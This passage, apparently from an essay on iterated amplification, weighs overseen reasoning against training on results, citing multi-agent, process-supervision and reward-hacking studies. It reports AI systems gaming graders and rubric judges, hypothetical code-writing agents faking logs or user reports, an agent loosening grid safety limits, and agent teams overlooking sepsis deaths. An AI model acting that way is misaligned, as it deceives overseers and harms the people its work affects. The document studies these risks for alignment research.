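This is a sensible way to divide up research, but a town buying a planning system compares finished products and doesn't care which technique made one better. Language models also learn to translate by imitating text, so Dai's objection applies fully to Christiano's later goal of competing with deep learning in general.

But if X starts as a pretrained language model, it can already translate well, regardless of the size of the questions H sees later. Splitting the work into small pieces would mainly make it harder for H to judge, and therefore improve, X's translations. It would also provide less protection than Christiano hoped, because X would already have learned from a huge amount of text that no overseer had approved.

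### Finding a string without trying them all

Dai raised a related worry about creative insights that come to someone after hours or years of thought. People can't inspect the mental habits that produce these insights, so they can't pass those habits on as subquestions. Christiano answered that if reinforcement learning can learn to be creative, so can amplification, because H and the copies of X can search through possible solutions. Dai objected that there would be far too many to search.

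They worked through this with a puzzle. The task is to find a string of 0s and 1s that passes a test, and the test depends on a second string, t. There are 2ᵈ strings of length d, so a search of all strings of length 20 takes 1,048,576 attempts, and each extra digit doubles the work. Saunders proposed to build up to longer strings:

1. H and copies of X search all the strings of a short length, such as 20.
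2. X trains on the results and learns shortcuts, such as which beginnings rarely lead to a solution.
3. H and the improved X search longer strings, skipping the branches that X has learned to rule out.
4. X trains on those results, and the process repeats.

Dai's counterexample was a shortcut that H can't use. Suppose X learns that the first digit of the solution almost always depends on whether the number of 1s in t is odd or even. X can then skip half the strings of length 20. H now needs a string of length 21, and asks one copy of X for a solution that begins with 0 and another for one that begins with 1. The shortcut only predicts the first digit, which H has already fixed in both questions, so each copy still has to try all 1,048,576 endings. H also can't look inside X to find out what it has learned.

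Saunders suggested that, before any search, H ask X how likely a search is to succeed if the string begins with 0, and how likely if it begins with 1. X can use its shortcut to answer without H knowing the shortcut. Suppose X picks the right half 98% of the time, and H searches all of the likelier half before the other. The average number of attempts falls from about 2.1 million to about 1.07 million, although, as Saunders noted, the worst case is no better. If X could answer this question reliably at every digit, H would need only 42 questions, two for each digit. AlphaZero's value network helps its search in the same way.

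Dai pointed out that not every shortcut takes this form. X might have learned a procedure that turns t directly into a list of good guesses. Saunders replied that H doesn't need every shortcut, only enough to search a little deeper in each round. A network that can run the procedure for length 20 might also be able to run it for length 21. He wasn't sure this solved the problem.

The exchange weakens the objection from hidden skills. H may not know how X judges bus routes, but can still ask X which of two half-finished plans is more promising. This is less safe than the puzzle suggests, because the puzzle has a test that shows at once whether a string is right. With bus plans, H may never find out if X's judgement is flawed, for example if X favours plans with few routes.

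### People working in short turns

The research organisation Ought tested the idea on people in its *Factored Cognition* project, which began with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can call on 100 fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Together you put in about 25 hours of work. If each copy also has 100 assistants, the total is over 2,500 hours, more than a working year, although nobody spends more than 15 minutes on the question. Ought wanted to know which problems people could solve this way, with each person making a small contribution without knowing the big picture.

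In Ought's relay programming experiment, people took turns at programming puzzles. Each person spent a few minutes on a puzzle, wrote their thoughts in a shared document and passed it on. One puzzle proposed for this kind of game asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, heard from a participant that the experiment went badly. People spent their turns catching up on the notes and repeated one another's work, until somebody ignored the document and solved the puzzle alone in one turn. This account is second-hand, although Wentworth thought it basically matched Ought's own write-up.

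*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes another group's attempt to use the format on mathematics. The teams struggled, but the organiser couldn't tell whether the cause was the problems, the teams or the software, and drew no conclusion about whether work split into pieces can match work done whole.

A relay is a harsh test of amplification. Each person inherits a half-finished problem and can't ask the previous person what a note meant. In amplification, H chooses the questions and can follow up on a confusing reply. The relay players were also different people with little practice, whereas X would have trained on the kinds of subquestions H asks.

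Handing over work would still take a lot of time, even between identical copies. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicted before anyone played the game that explaining the cubes puzzle from one turn to the next would slow the work down more than fifty-fold. A puzzle that takes one person five hours would then need over 250 hours, or more than 1,500 ten-minute turns. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, and that people would do better with 30-minute turns.

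### Whether organisations are a fair comparison

In 2022 Wentworth published a broader criticism of attempts to align AI by splitting up problems. He thought humans are bad at dividing work, and that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would know it. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but he expected an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He expected a similar advantage from a product designer who can also write code. For centuries companies have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but Wentworth saw no good general solution.

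He accepted that some work splits well, including work on production lines. But he argued that a long project contains a great many subproblems, and one that people can't split is enough to ruin it. He also expected a large tree of people to pass on whatever messages were most persuasive, true or not, even if everyone in it was honest.

Dai, who was sceptical of iterated amplification for other reasons, thought the comparison with companies was unfair. Economists mostly explain waste in organisations by their members' conflicting interests, and copies of one person don't have conflicting interests. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Shah added a difference that seems more important for competitiveness. A company has to teach its working methods to every new employee, but a developer who finds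 a good way for copies of X to work together has to train only one model.

Wentworth described his post as a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions, and it contains no measurements. His standard is also stricter than competitiveness requires. If H can't split one kind of subproblem, X falls behind a rival by whatever the rival gains from solving that subproblem whole. The alignment tax could be small or large, depending on how much of the work involves such subproblems.

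### Teams of AI agents against one agent

Since 2025, developers have run many teams of AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task in many steps). Such a team resembles one amplification step, with a model as the overseer.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, Anthropic's research tool uses a lead agent that plans a search and divides it among several other agents. In the company's internal tests, this system beat a single agent by 90.2%, even though the other agents ran on a smaller model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had been sceptical of such systems, was persuaded. One of Anthropic's examples was finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. That task is easy to split because each company's board can be looked up separately.

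Anthropic reported that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent also uses more tokens than a chat, so a team's overhead relative to a single agent is smaller, but part of the 90.2% gain probably came from the extra computation.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams and single agents the same computational budget. They compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The effect of working in a team depended mostly on the task:

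| Task | Type of team | Performance compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Central coordinator | 80.8% better |
| Web browsing | Agents that talk to one another directly | 9.2% better |
| Planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones | Every type tested | 39% to 70% worse |

These are relative changes, so an 80.8% gain would raise a score of 35% to about 63%. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses on planning to the fixed budget, because using part of it for coordination left each agent less for reasoning.

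They also found that once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task right, adding agents tended to make the result worse. This would be a problem for iterated amplification, because X is supposed to keep improving, and the benefit of consulting copies might vanish as X became good. The 45% figure is rough, since their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results.

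The equal budget also makes their test stricter than amplification requires. H can use far more computation than one copy of X, because training turns the result into a fast model. A fairer test would give the team ten or a hundred times the budget and measure whether it then beats a single call. It would also need to include planning, where splitting the reasoning may itself be the problem.

Using more agents also adds errors. Kim and colleagues measured that teams amplified errors 17.2-fold when their members worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work before combining it. Iterated amplification is closer to the second kind of team because H reads all the replies, but H can catch only the errors that are visible in a reply.

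Larger teams of agents use more tokens to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests with agents that built web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Tokens per agent rose in larger teams, so total token use grew faster than team size. This is another reason to prefer many rounds with a few subquestions each.

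According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a single agent with a library of skills in place of a team's separate members can come close to the team's performance with far fewer tokens. The agent gets worse once the library passes a certain size, mainly because it confuses similar skills. It is encouraging for distillation that one agent can absorb much of a team's ability, but this also means that a rival can get the same ability without an overseer.

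### Problems that fall between the pieces

An amplified system could do its task well and still be less safe than a single copy. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager split it into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

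The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between staying within the budget and saving lives. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. Within the budget it could treat only 14, half of those with sepsis.

The teams tended to put money first. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How safely a model behaves alone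 is therefore a poor predictor of how safely a team of its copies will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient records, and when an agent on a team did see that patients would die, it was less likely to try to fix the problem. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the gap disappeared.

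Group chats helped some models on the sepsis task, but not reliably. Neither having the agents review one another's work nor telling every agent that it was responsible for safety closed the gap. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any file.

All the models were Claude models, and the tasks forced a choice between two goals, so the results concern values more than ability. But H splits tasks much as the manager did, so three copies of X might report accurately on a bus plan's costs, waiting times and construction risks without anyone noticing that the hospital loses its only bus stop. Adding a safety lead is hard to combine with Christiano's safety argument, because a safety lead has to see the whole system, while a low-bandwidth overseer is safe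 from manipulation only because it never sees that much at once.

### Teams that proved theorems

In 2026, developers used teams of dozens or thousands of AI agents to prove major mathematical results, some of which had been open problems for decades, and to turn long human proofs into a form that a computer can check. The results show that many copies of a model can coordinate on very hard work, which one would not expect from Wentworth's comparison with companies.

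Mathematics, however, is unusually easy to divide. A lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one, has an exact statement, so an agent can prove it without knowing why the other agents need it. When the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step and rejects wrong proofs, so errors can't spread in the same way as they did through the teams that Kim and colleagues studied. If the agents can't prove a lemma, they look for another route to the larger result.

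The agents could also work on a lemma for as long as they needed and read whatever they liked, so their success is evidence that work can be split into large pieces, but it doesn't show that a low-bandwidth overseer would succeed. H has no checker for the bus plan and can't state exactly what a good answer to a subquestion would be. Where a checker exists, a rival can train a model directly on whether its proofs pass, without any overseer.

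## What training on results can reach that overseen steps may not

When a rival method rewards a model only for its results, a checker saves an overseer's time and also lets the model use any approach that works, including one that no overseer would have suggested or could have judged in advance. In iterated amplification, X can find its own route to an answer, but it learns from answers that H reached through steps H understood. If a better answer looks wrong to H, training pushes X away from it.

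Suppose journeys get shorter on average when every third bus skips the busiest stop, because the buses no longer bunch up. A model rewarded for shorter journeys in an accurate traffic simulation would find this after enough attempts, but a planner who saw the step in a plan would probably reject it.

But H can approve steps that H would never have thought of, and a copy of X might be able to explain the bunching. Training on results has an advantage only when a good step still looks bad to H after H has asked about it.

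### Reading the code or running it

Christiano illustrates the difference with an AI that writes software for a business. The owner can read the code, ask the AI to explain its decisions and judge the software without running it. Or the owner can run it, measure how much computing power it uses and see what users say in the first hour. Researchers call the first approach process supervision and the second outcome-based training. Iterated amplification relies mostly on process supervision, since H judges the bus plan with a lot of help but without anyone running the buses.

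Christiano thinks that judging an AI's work without seeing its results may handicap the AI, though he doesn't know by how much. Running an engineer's code is an extremely useful way to evaluate the engineer, and it matters more as the engineer gets better and the evaluator understands fewer of the engineer's decisions. The handicap should therefore grow as AI improves, unless the overseer improves too, which is the purpose of amplification.

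### Steps against answers in school mathematics

Mathematics is convenient for comparing the two approaches because a program can check the final answer and a person can check the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on word problems for schoolchildren. One version learned only from final answers, by writing 96 solutions to each problem and training on those that ended in the right number. Another learned to copy solutions written by people.

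Uesato and colleagues counted wrong answers, and also how often a right answer came from a solution with at least one wrong step:

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, with a reward model choosing among 96 attempts | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions, with a reward model choosing among 96 attempts | 14.8% | 4.4% |

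Models trained on final answers solved nearly the same share of problems with far less human input, one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds. They also made more wrong steps. In one solution, the model multiplied by two because "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right total. The figures for wrong steps are noisy because the two raters of each solution often disagreed.

These reward models were trained only on whether final answers were right, but their scores matched people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer itself. They warn that this may be special to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. A bus plan with a wrong step, such as leaving out a cost, can easily earn a high satisfaction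 score.

They also concluded that process-based methods must improve human understanding to compete in general, and they named amplification and debate as ways to do it. For example, a developer can train a model to lay out computer chips by rewarding low power use and small area, but process supervision would need someone who knows chip design in detail.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder competition problems and many more human judgements. Labellers marked 800,000 lines from 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A reward model trained to predict these labels then chose the solution it rated highest from many attempts at each test problem, and its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems.

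A reward model trained only on final answers did clearly worse than one trained on steps. On exam questions newer than the models' training data, the reward model trained on steps solved 72.9% and the one trained on answers solved 63.8%, while taking the most common answer solved 61.3%. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test on smaller models, with their best step-trained model replacing the labellers. In that test, training on step labels gave better results than training on answers at every amount of data.

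This looks like good news for overseen steps, but the setting was favourable. The labellers saw mainly solutions that the current reward model rated highly but the answer key marked wrong, so each of these exposed a mistake in the reward model. Choosing solutions this way made the labels 2.6 times as useful in the smaller tests. A developer who trains a model on bus plans has no answer key to find such cases.

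Lightman and colleagues also never trained the model that wrote the solutions. They used the reward model only to choose among finished attempts, so the model writing them had no opportunity to learn what fooled the reward model.

### DeepSeek's training on answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model at scale by rewarding its answers. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, and skipped the usual stage of learning from written examples. At each of 10,400 steps, the model tried 32 questions 16 times each. It earned a reward for a correct answer in the required format, with no constraint on how it reasoned.

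This model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 maths competition. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and go back when an approach failed. DeepSeek had expected something like this, arguing that a model that copies human reasoning can do no better than the examples, and that written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that produced them.

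A result from DeepSeek weakly supports this argument. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the company started again with a few thousand examples of readable, human-like reasoning. That version scored lower than R1-Zero on AIME, at 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. More training on results raised the score to 79.8%. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language also reduced performance slightly, which is a small alignment tax for reasoning that people can read.

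However, checking one's work and starting again are good habits in maths. R1-Zero found these methods even though they were missing from the written examples, and an overseer who watched it use them would have had no reason to object. The experiment is evidence against training a model to copy what people have written, but it is much weaker evidence against a scheme in which people, with help, judge the model's own attempts.

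DeepSeek had tried judging steps too, and gave three reasons for giving it up:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models were not good enough, and people could not label enough of them.
- Training against a learned judge of steps inevitably teaches a model to exploit the judge's mistakes, and retraining the judge takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

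Its other failed attempt was closer to iterated amplification. Following AlphaZero, the researchers had the model break its answers into parts and searched through possible continuations, using a value model to estimate which were promising. They trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. There are vastly more possible next passages of text than the few dozen moves a chess player can choose among, and when the researchers limited the choices, the search got stuck on mediocre answers. They also struggled to train a value model that could judge half-finished reasoning.

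The human overseer in iterated amplification doesn't search through continuations one by one, so the first difficulty may not apply. The second probably does, because the overseer also needs to know which half-finished line of work is worth continuing. DeepSeek said its failures did not show that either approach could not work.

Other models could learn from R1 by imitation. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of its own training on results, and 72.6% when it was trained to copy R1's answers instead. Copying spread the ability well, but the ability first had to be developed in a larger model.

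### What later experiments changed

Experiments in 2026 make the case against judging steps look weaker than it did in DeepSeek's account. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models solved 33.1% of school maths problems before training, 53.8% after training on answers and 63.7% after training on steps. Mixtures of the two rewards did worse than steps alone. The worst mixture, nine parts answer to one part step, reached 49.3%, which is lower than answers alone and suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

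In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), agents trained to analyse data with rewards for results only stopped improving after about 200 training steps, because they had settled into a narrow set of approaches. Agents that also earned rewards for good steps in their analysis kept exploring and improving. An overseer who comments on steps could help in the same way on other long tasks.

However, *PRPO* (2026) found that training on step rewards alone tends to collapse, which it attributed to fluctuations in the rewards. It addressed this by tying the step rewards to the result. The step judge in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also improved with outcome data. Increasing the outcome data from the same amount as the step data to nine times as much, while keeping the step data fixed, raised the accuracy of models trained with the judge from about 63.2% to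 65.8%.

DeepSeek's second complaint, the lack of good labels for steps, is also weaker now. One method marks a step as good if attempts that continue from it often reach the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) had a model label every step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer was right, and rewarded only the prediction. Checking the steps carefully helps with the prediction, so the model learned to find faulty steps. A model with four billion parameters learned to do this well from 3,200 solutions. *LeanPRM* (2026) took its step labels from the proof checker Lean.

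None of these methods needs an overseer who understands the steps, because they all get their information from an answer key or a checker and spread it over the reasoning. They are evidence that feedback on steps need not make a model weaker, but a developer can't use them to train on bus plans, and they don't restrict the model to methods that people approve of. They also don't remove the third complaint. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a learned judge of steps can be biased and models can game it, whereas a reliable check of the answer is hard to fool but gives sparse feedback.

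### A model that learned to judge proofs

DeepSeek itself returned to judging reasoning in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explained that rewarding final answers had nearly exhausted the competitions that ask for a number, but doesn't work for theorems, where the proof is the whole answer. Models trained on final answers still wrote faulty proofs and often accepted faulty proofs as valid. The researchers built a judge of proofs in several stages:

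1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A model, the verifier, learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score.
2. The verifier could earn full reward for a correct low score even if it had invented the flaws. Mathematicians therefore also scored its criticisms, and another model learned from these scores to check whether a reported flaw was real. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the checking model.
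3. A proof writer trained on the verifier's scores. It also earned reward for judging its own proofs honestly.
4. As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find. The verifier then examined each new proof many times, and the checking model voted on every flaw it reported. The pooled verdicts became training data for the next verifier.

The last stage is structured like iterated amplification, with the pooled checks in place of the amplified system and the next verifier in place of X. In the final two rounds, the pooled verdicts replaced all human labels, and in spot checks they agreed well with the experts' verdicts.

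The finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The model used a great deal of computation at test time, keeping 64 candidate proofs for each problem, checking each proof 64 times and revising them for up to 16 rounds.

This is the most encouraging of the experiments for iterated amplification, because training with a judge of reasoning got further than rewarding answers could. But whether a proof is valid is a matter of fact, and mathematicians could still determine it by checking. Repeating the judge's check helps because a second reading may catch a flaw that the first missed, though not a mistake that all the copies share.

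### Work that no program can mark

DeepSeek's scores also show what training on results leaves out. R1-Zero and the company's conventional chat model, DeepSeek-V3, came from the same pretrained model:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, maths competition | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% |
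| Open-ended requests, with a model as judge | 85.5% | 53.6% |

The pretrained model had scored 58.6% on following instructions, so training on results made it worse at this. The finished R1 scored 83.3% on following instructions and 92.3% on open-ended requests, but only after DeepSeek had added written examples and a reward model that predicts which answers people find helpful. DeepSeek used that reward model only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using it for longer taught R1 to exploit it. DeepSeek wrote that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks, such as writing, that lack a reliable reward.

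The gap seems to have persisted. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The same month, Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Two leading models that roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks were 17 points apart when people graded this work, so scores on checkable tasks poorly predicted performance on open-ended ones.

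Some ability carries over from tasks with checkable results to other tasks. R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on broad tests of knowledge, and its developers were surprised to see gains in the humanities and social sciences, which they thought might come from longer reasoning. A rival to iterated amplification that trains mostly on mathematics and code may therefore improve at planning buses too, without anyone having to judge a bus plan. If ability carried over fully, the shortage of checkable tasks would hardly slow the rival down, but Epoch's results suggest that it falls well short of that.

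### Learning to please the grader

Outcome-based training has a drawback even where results are easy to measure. In Christiano's example, the owner wants code that works, but the training rewards code that seems to work during the first hour, so it also favours software that hides signs of trouble, alters the logs or fakes user reports. If the owner discovers this a month later and trains against it, the AI may learn to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways that nobody will notice within a month. Christiano put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at about 40% if developers keep using roughly today's methods, and called the figure a wild guess.

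One reader objected that such an AI would harm a business much as a dishonest employee does, and that the business would act to protect itself. Christiano agreed that tampering would cost businesses money. But he thought a company could usually make any visible problem go away with a little more training, without finding out whether it had removed the cause.

A July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides direct evidence that training on rewards makes models put more weight on what their grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

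Uesato and colleagues argued that process supervision avoids the incentive to tamper. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction over a year gains from steering them towards tastes that are easy to satisfy. If an overseer instead judges each action when the assistant takes it, later changes in the users' tastes don't affect the reward. The assistant might still change their tastes by accident, but training doesn't select for it.

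Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to make the danger precise in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes, and an agent maximises a fixed reward that only approximates them. They define catastrophe using two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's preferences achieves little, so things stay roughly as they are. An agent that understands the world perfectly, but maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's preferences, rearranges the world in ways the designer would hate. They call a result catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a threshold between these two baselines.

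Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences the reward must contain to keep the agent above that threshold. Under their conditions, this minimum is prohibitively large. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. A designer can forbid this once someone notices it, but can't list every such trick in advance.

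The theorem assumes a fixed reward and an extremely capable agent. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. They still accept the case for outcome-based training. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, and they think the great promise of superintelligence depends on such rewards. Christiano hopes that a large enough team of overseers and copies of the AI could work out how to cure it.

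As with over-optimisation, iterated amplification is less exposed to this problem when X copies answers than when it trains on H's scores.

### Whether amplification would do better on open-ended work

When no program can mark a task, training on results also needs a judge, so the comparison depends on which method has the better one. Ye and Benton found that a model writing short stories learned far more from a strong judge than from a weak one. But even the strong judge's scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points between readings, and after long enough training on those scores the model's stories lost their variety, so Ye and Benton cut the training short.

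In iterated amplification, the better judgement has to come from a person and copies of the model in training, without help from a stronger model. The Google DeepMind fact-checking test and Shao and colleagues' pooled checks of proofs tested parts of this, but neither trained a model on open-ended work with an amplified overseer as its judge. A direct test would train one model this way on a task such as writing experiment plans, train a second with the same amount of computation and an unaided judge, and have independent experts compare the results.

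Epoch AI's findings give some reason to expect a gain from amplification. The models it tested reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Epoch's staff noticed these faults when they read the work, so an overseer can recognise faults of this kind. But overseers don't have enough reading time to turn that recognition into a training signal, and amplification is a proposal for getting more judgement out of each hour they spend reading.

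### Which abilities the objection covers

The objection is strongest for abilities whose results a machine can measure quickly and correctly, but whose methods people can't follow. Examples are chip layout and any part of a bus network that a simulator models accurately, such as the timing of traffic lights. A planner who rejects every timing that looks odd will do worse than a rival who runs the simulator. The developer of the amplified system could also run the simulator and combine the result with the overseer's approval, as Google DeepMind did in its MONA experiments, but this would somewhat weaken the safety argument.

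Competition mathematics is a weaker example than R1's scores make it look, because people can read the reasoning and would approve of most of it. Training on results saves labour in mathematics, and nobody has to decide what a good step is, but the experiments give no evidence that it reaches proofs an amplified overseer would have to reject.

For work like planning a whole transit network, the result arrives after ten years and nobody agrees on how to score it. A rival method that trains on results then has none to use, and must rely on a judge or on whatever ability carries over from mathematics and code. The objection that training on results can reach further than overseen steps mostly fails here, although the rival's model may still have knowledge, such as patterns in ticket data, that an overseer can't verify.

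Many commercial tasks have results that are quick to measure and easy to fake, such as user reports from the first hour. A system trained on such a measure will score better on it than one trained by iterated amplification, but may be worse in ways that take months to show. A buyer who compares the two after an hour will probably choose the one trained on the measure.

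## Mixing amplification with rewards for results

A developer can combine overseen steps with rewards for results. Several designs use reinforcement learning with an overseer, in the hope of regaining some of the ability that unrestricted training would give. They differ mainly in whether the reward depends on outside results and how far ahead the model has a reason to plan.

### The amplified system's score as the reward

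X can train on the amplified system's scores instead of copying its answers. Christiano and colleagues expected this in many important applications. X writes many bus plans, H scores them with help from copies of X, and X learns to write plans that score well. The reward doesn't depend on outside results, so this is still process supervision, but X can search for plans that H would never have written.

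Hubinger calls this approval-based amplification. He thought it could outperform copying if people recognise good ideas much better than they produce them, because X could then propose a route that no planner had thought of and H could still approve it. X might also learn faster, since a judgement of a plan may give it more information than a measure of how closely it copied one.

Part of the safety argument still holds, because each score covers one answer and X gains nothing by influencing later answers. But the ideal limit is no longer HCH, the tree made only of people. It is a tree that alternates people with models, where each model chooses its answers to win the approval of a person who relies on an older model. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree. One fix is for H to decide on an answer before seeing X's plan, then score the plan by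 how close it comes to that answer. This restores HCH as the limit but again ties X to H's own answers.

Hubinger also pointed out that a model which games the overseer can look competitive for a while. Developers will notice if its bad ideas fail quickly. But the faults in a plan for a transit network take ten years to show, and until then a bad plan will look good if it is persuasive.

### What training against rubrics has shown

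The closest current practice to this is rubric-based reinforcement learning, which developers use for open-ended tasks such as medical advice. Each question has its own rubric, with criteria such as "explains how the hospital keeps its night service". A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Like amplification, this splits a hard judgement into small questions, but no person takes part once training has started.

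Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge or a strong one, and had three more capable models check the marks. They looked at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit, and counted how often all three checkers rejected the credit:

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
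|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end. This supports the idea behind amplification that a better overseer allows more training before the model starts to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

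Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required point, or was only on the right topic. For example, such a judge would accept that a bus plan has enough drivers because the plan discusses drivers.

A better judge could not make up for a poor rubric. Even with the strong judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The criteria in these rubrics could only add marks. In amplification, H's subquestions serve as the criteria, so an overseer who asks only whether a plan covers each topic would probably get long plans that cover every topic badly.

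Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried a remedy for over-optimisation that needs no extra calls to the judge. At each training step they ignored a random 30 to 50% of the criteria, so that no single trick would raise the score every time. In their main science experiment, they checked the results with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much to run and was not used in training. Its scores fell 21.5 points from their peak without the remedy and 16 to 18 points with it, and the peaks were about the same. The remedy slows over-optimisation, but the developer still has to know when to stop training.

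Rewarding results can also keep a model from exploiting rewards for steps. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a judge model that looks up evidence before it gives a verdict. When only correct verdicts were rewarded, the judge searched too little, and when searches were rewarded regardless of the verdict, it searched too much. Rewarding searches only when the verdict was right avoided both problems. This method requires knowing the correct verdicts, which a developer working on bus plans doesn't. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work that used checkable rewards for questions with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended ones, and did better than with either alone.

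### Hubinger's two hybrids

Hubinger described two designs that add rewards for results directly to amplification. He ran no experiments on either, so his conclusions are arguments about what could happen.

In *amplification with an auxiliary RL objective*, X has three training objectives: to imitate the amplified system, to help H do well in some environment, and to lower the amplified system's estimate of the chance that X will do something catastrophic. For example, H might use X's answers to design a timetable, which is then tested in a traffic simulator, and X would get more reward for a shorter average journey. X can't change the timetable directly, so it has to present its ideas in a form H can use, which might make X easier to oversee. But X also has an incentive to tell H whatever leads to a high-scoring timetable, whether or not it is true.

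The safety argument depends on how the developer handles the reward during training. If the developer reduces its weight to zero, X ends up approximating HCH, with the same safety case and performance as plain amplification. The reward then only speeds up learning, and only if the timetables it favours are close to those HCH would choose, because the copying otherwise removes them. The developer could instead keep the reward and limit how far X can move from HCH. Hubinger thought this might help or hurt performance, and its safety would depend on how the developer measures the distance and whether small departures from HCH are harmful.

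He thought the reward could make training significantly more competitive, especially on long tasks where it is hard to tell which step led to success. But the developer has to pay to run the environment, and it becomes harder to verify that X cares only about its current answer, because the reward depends on a whole sequence of events.

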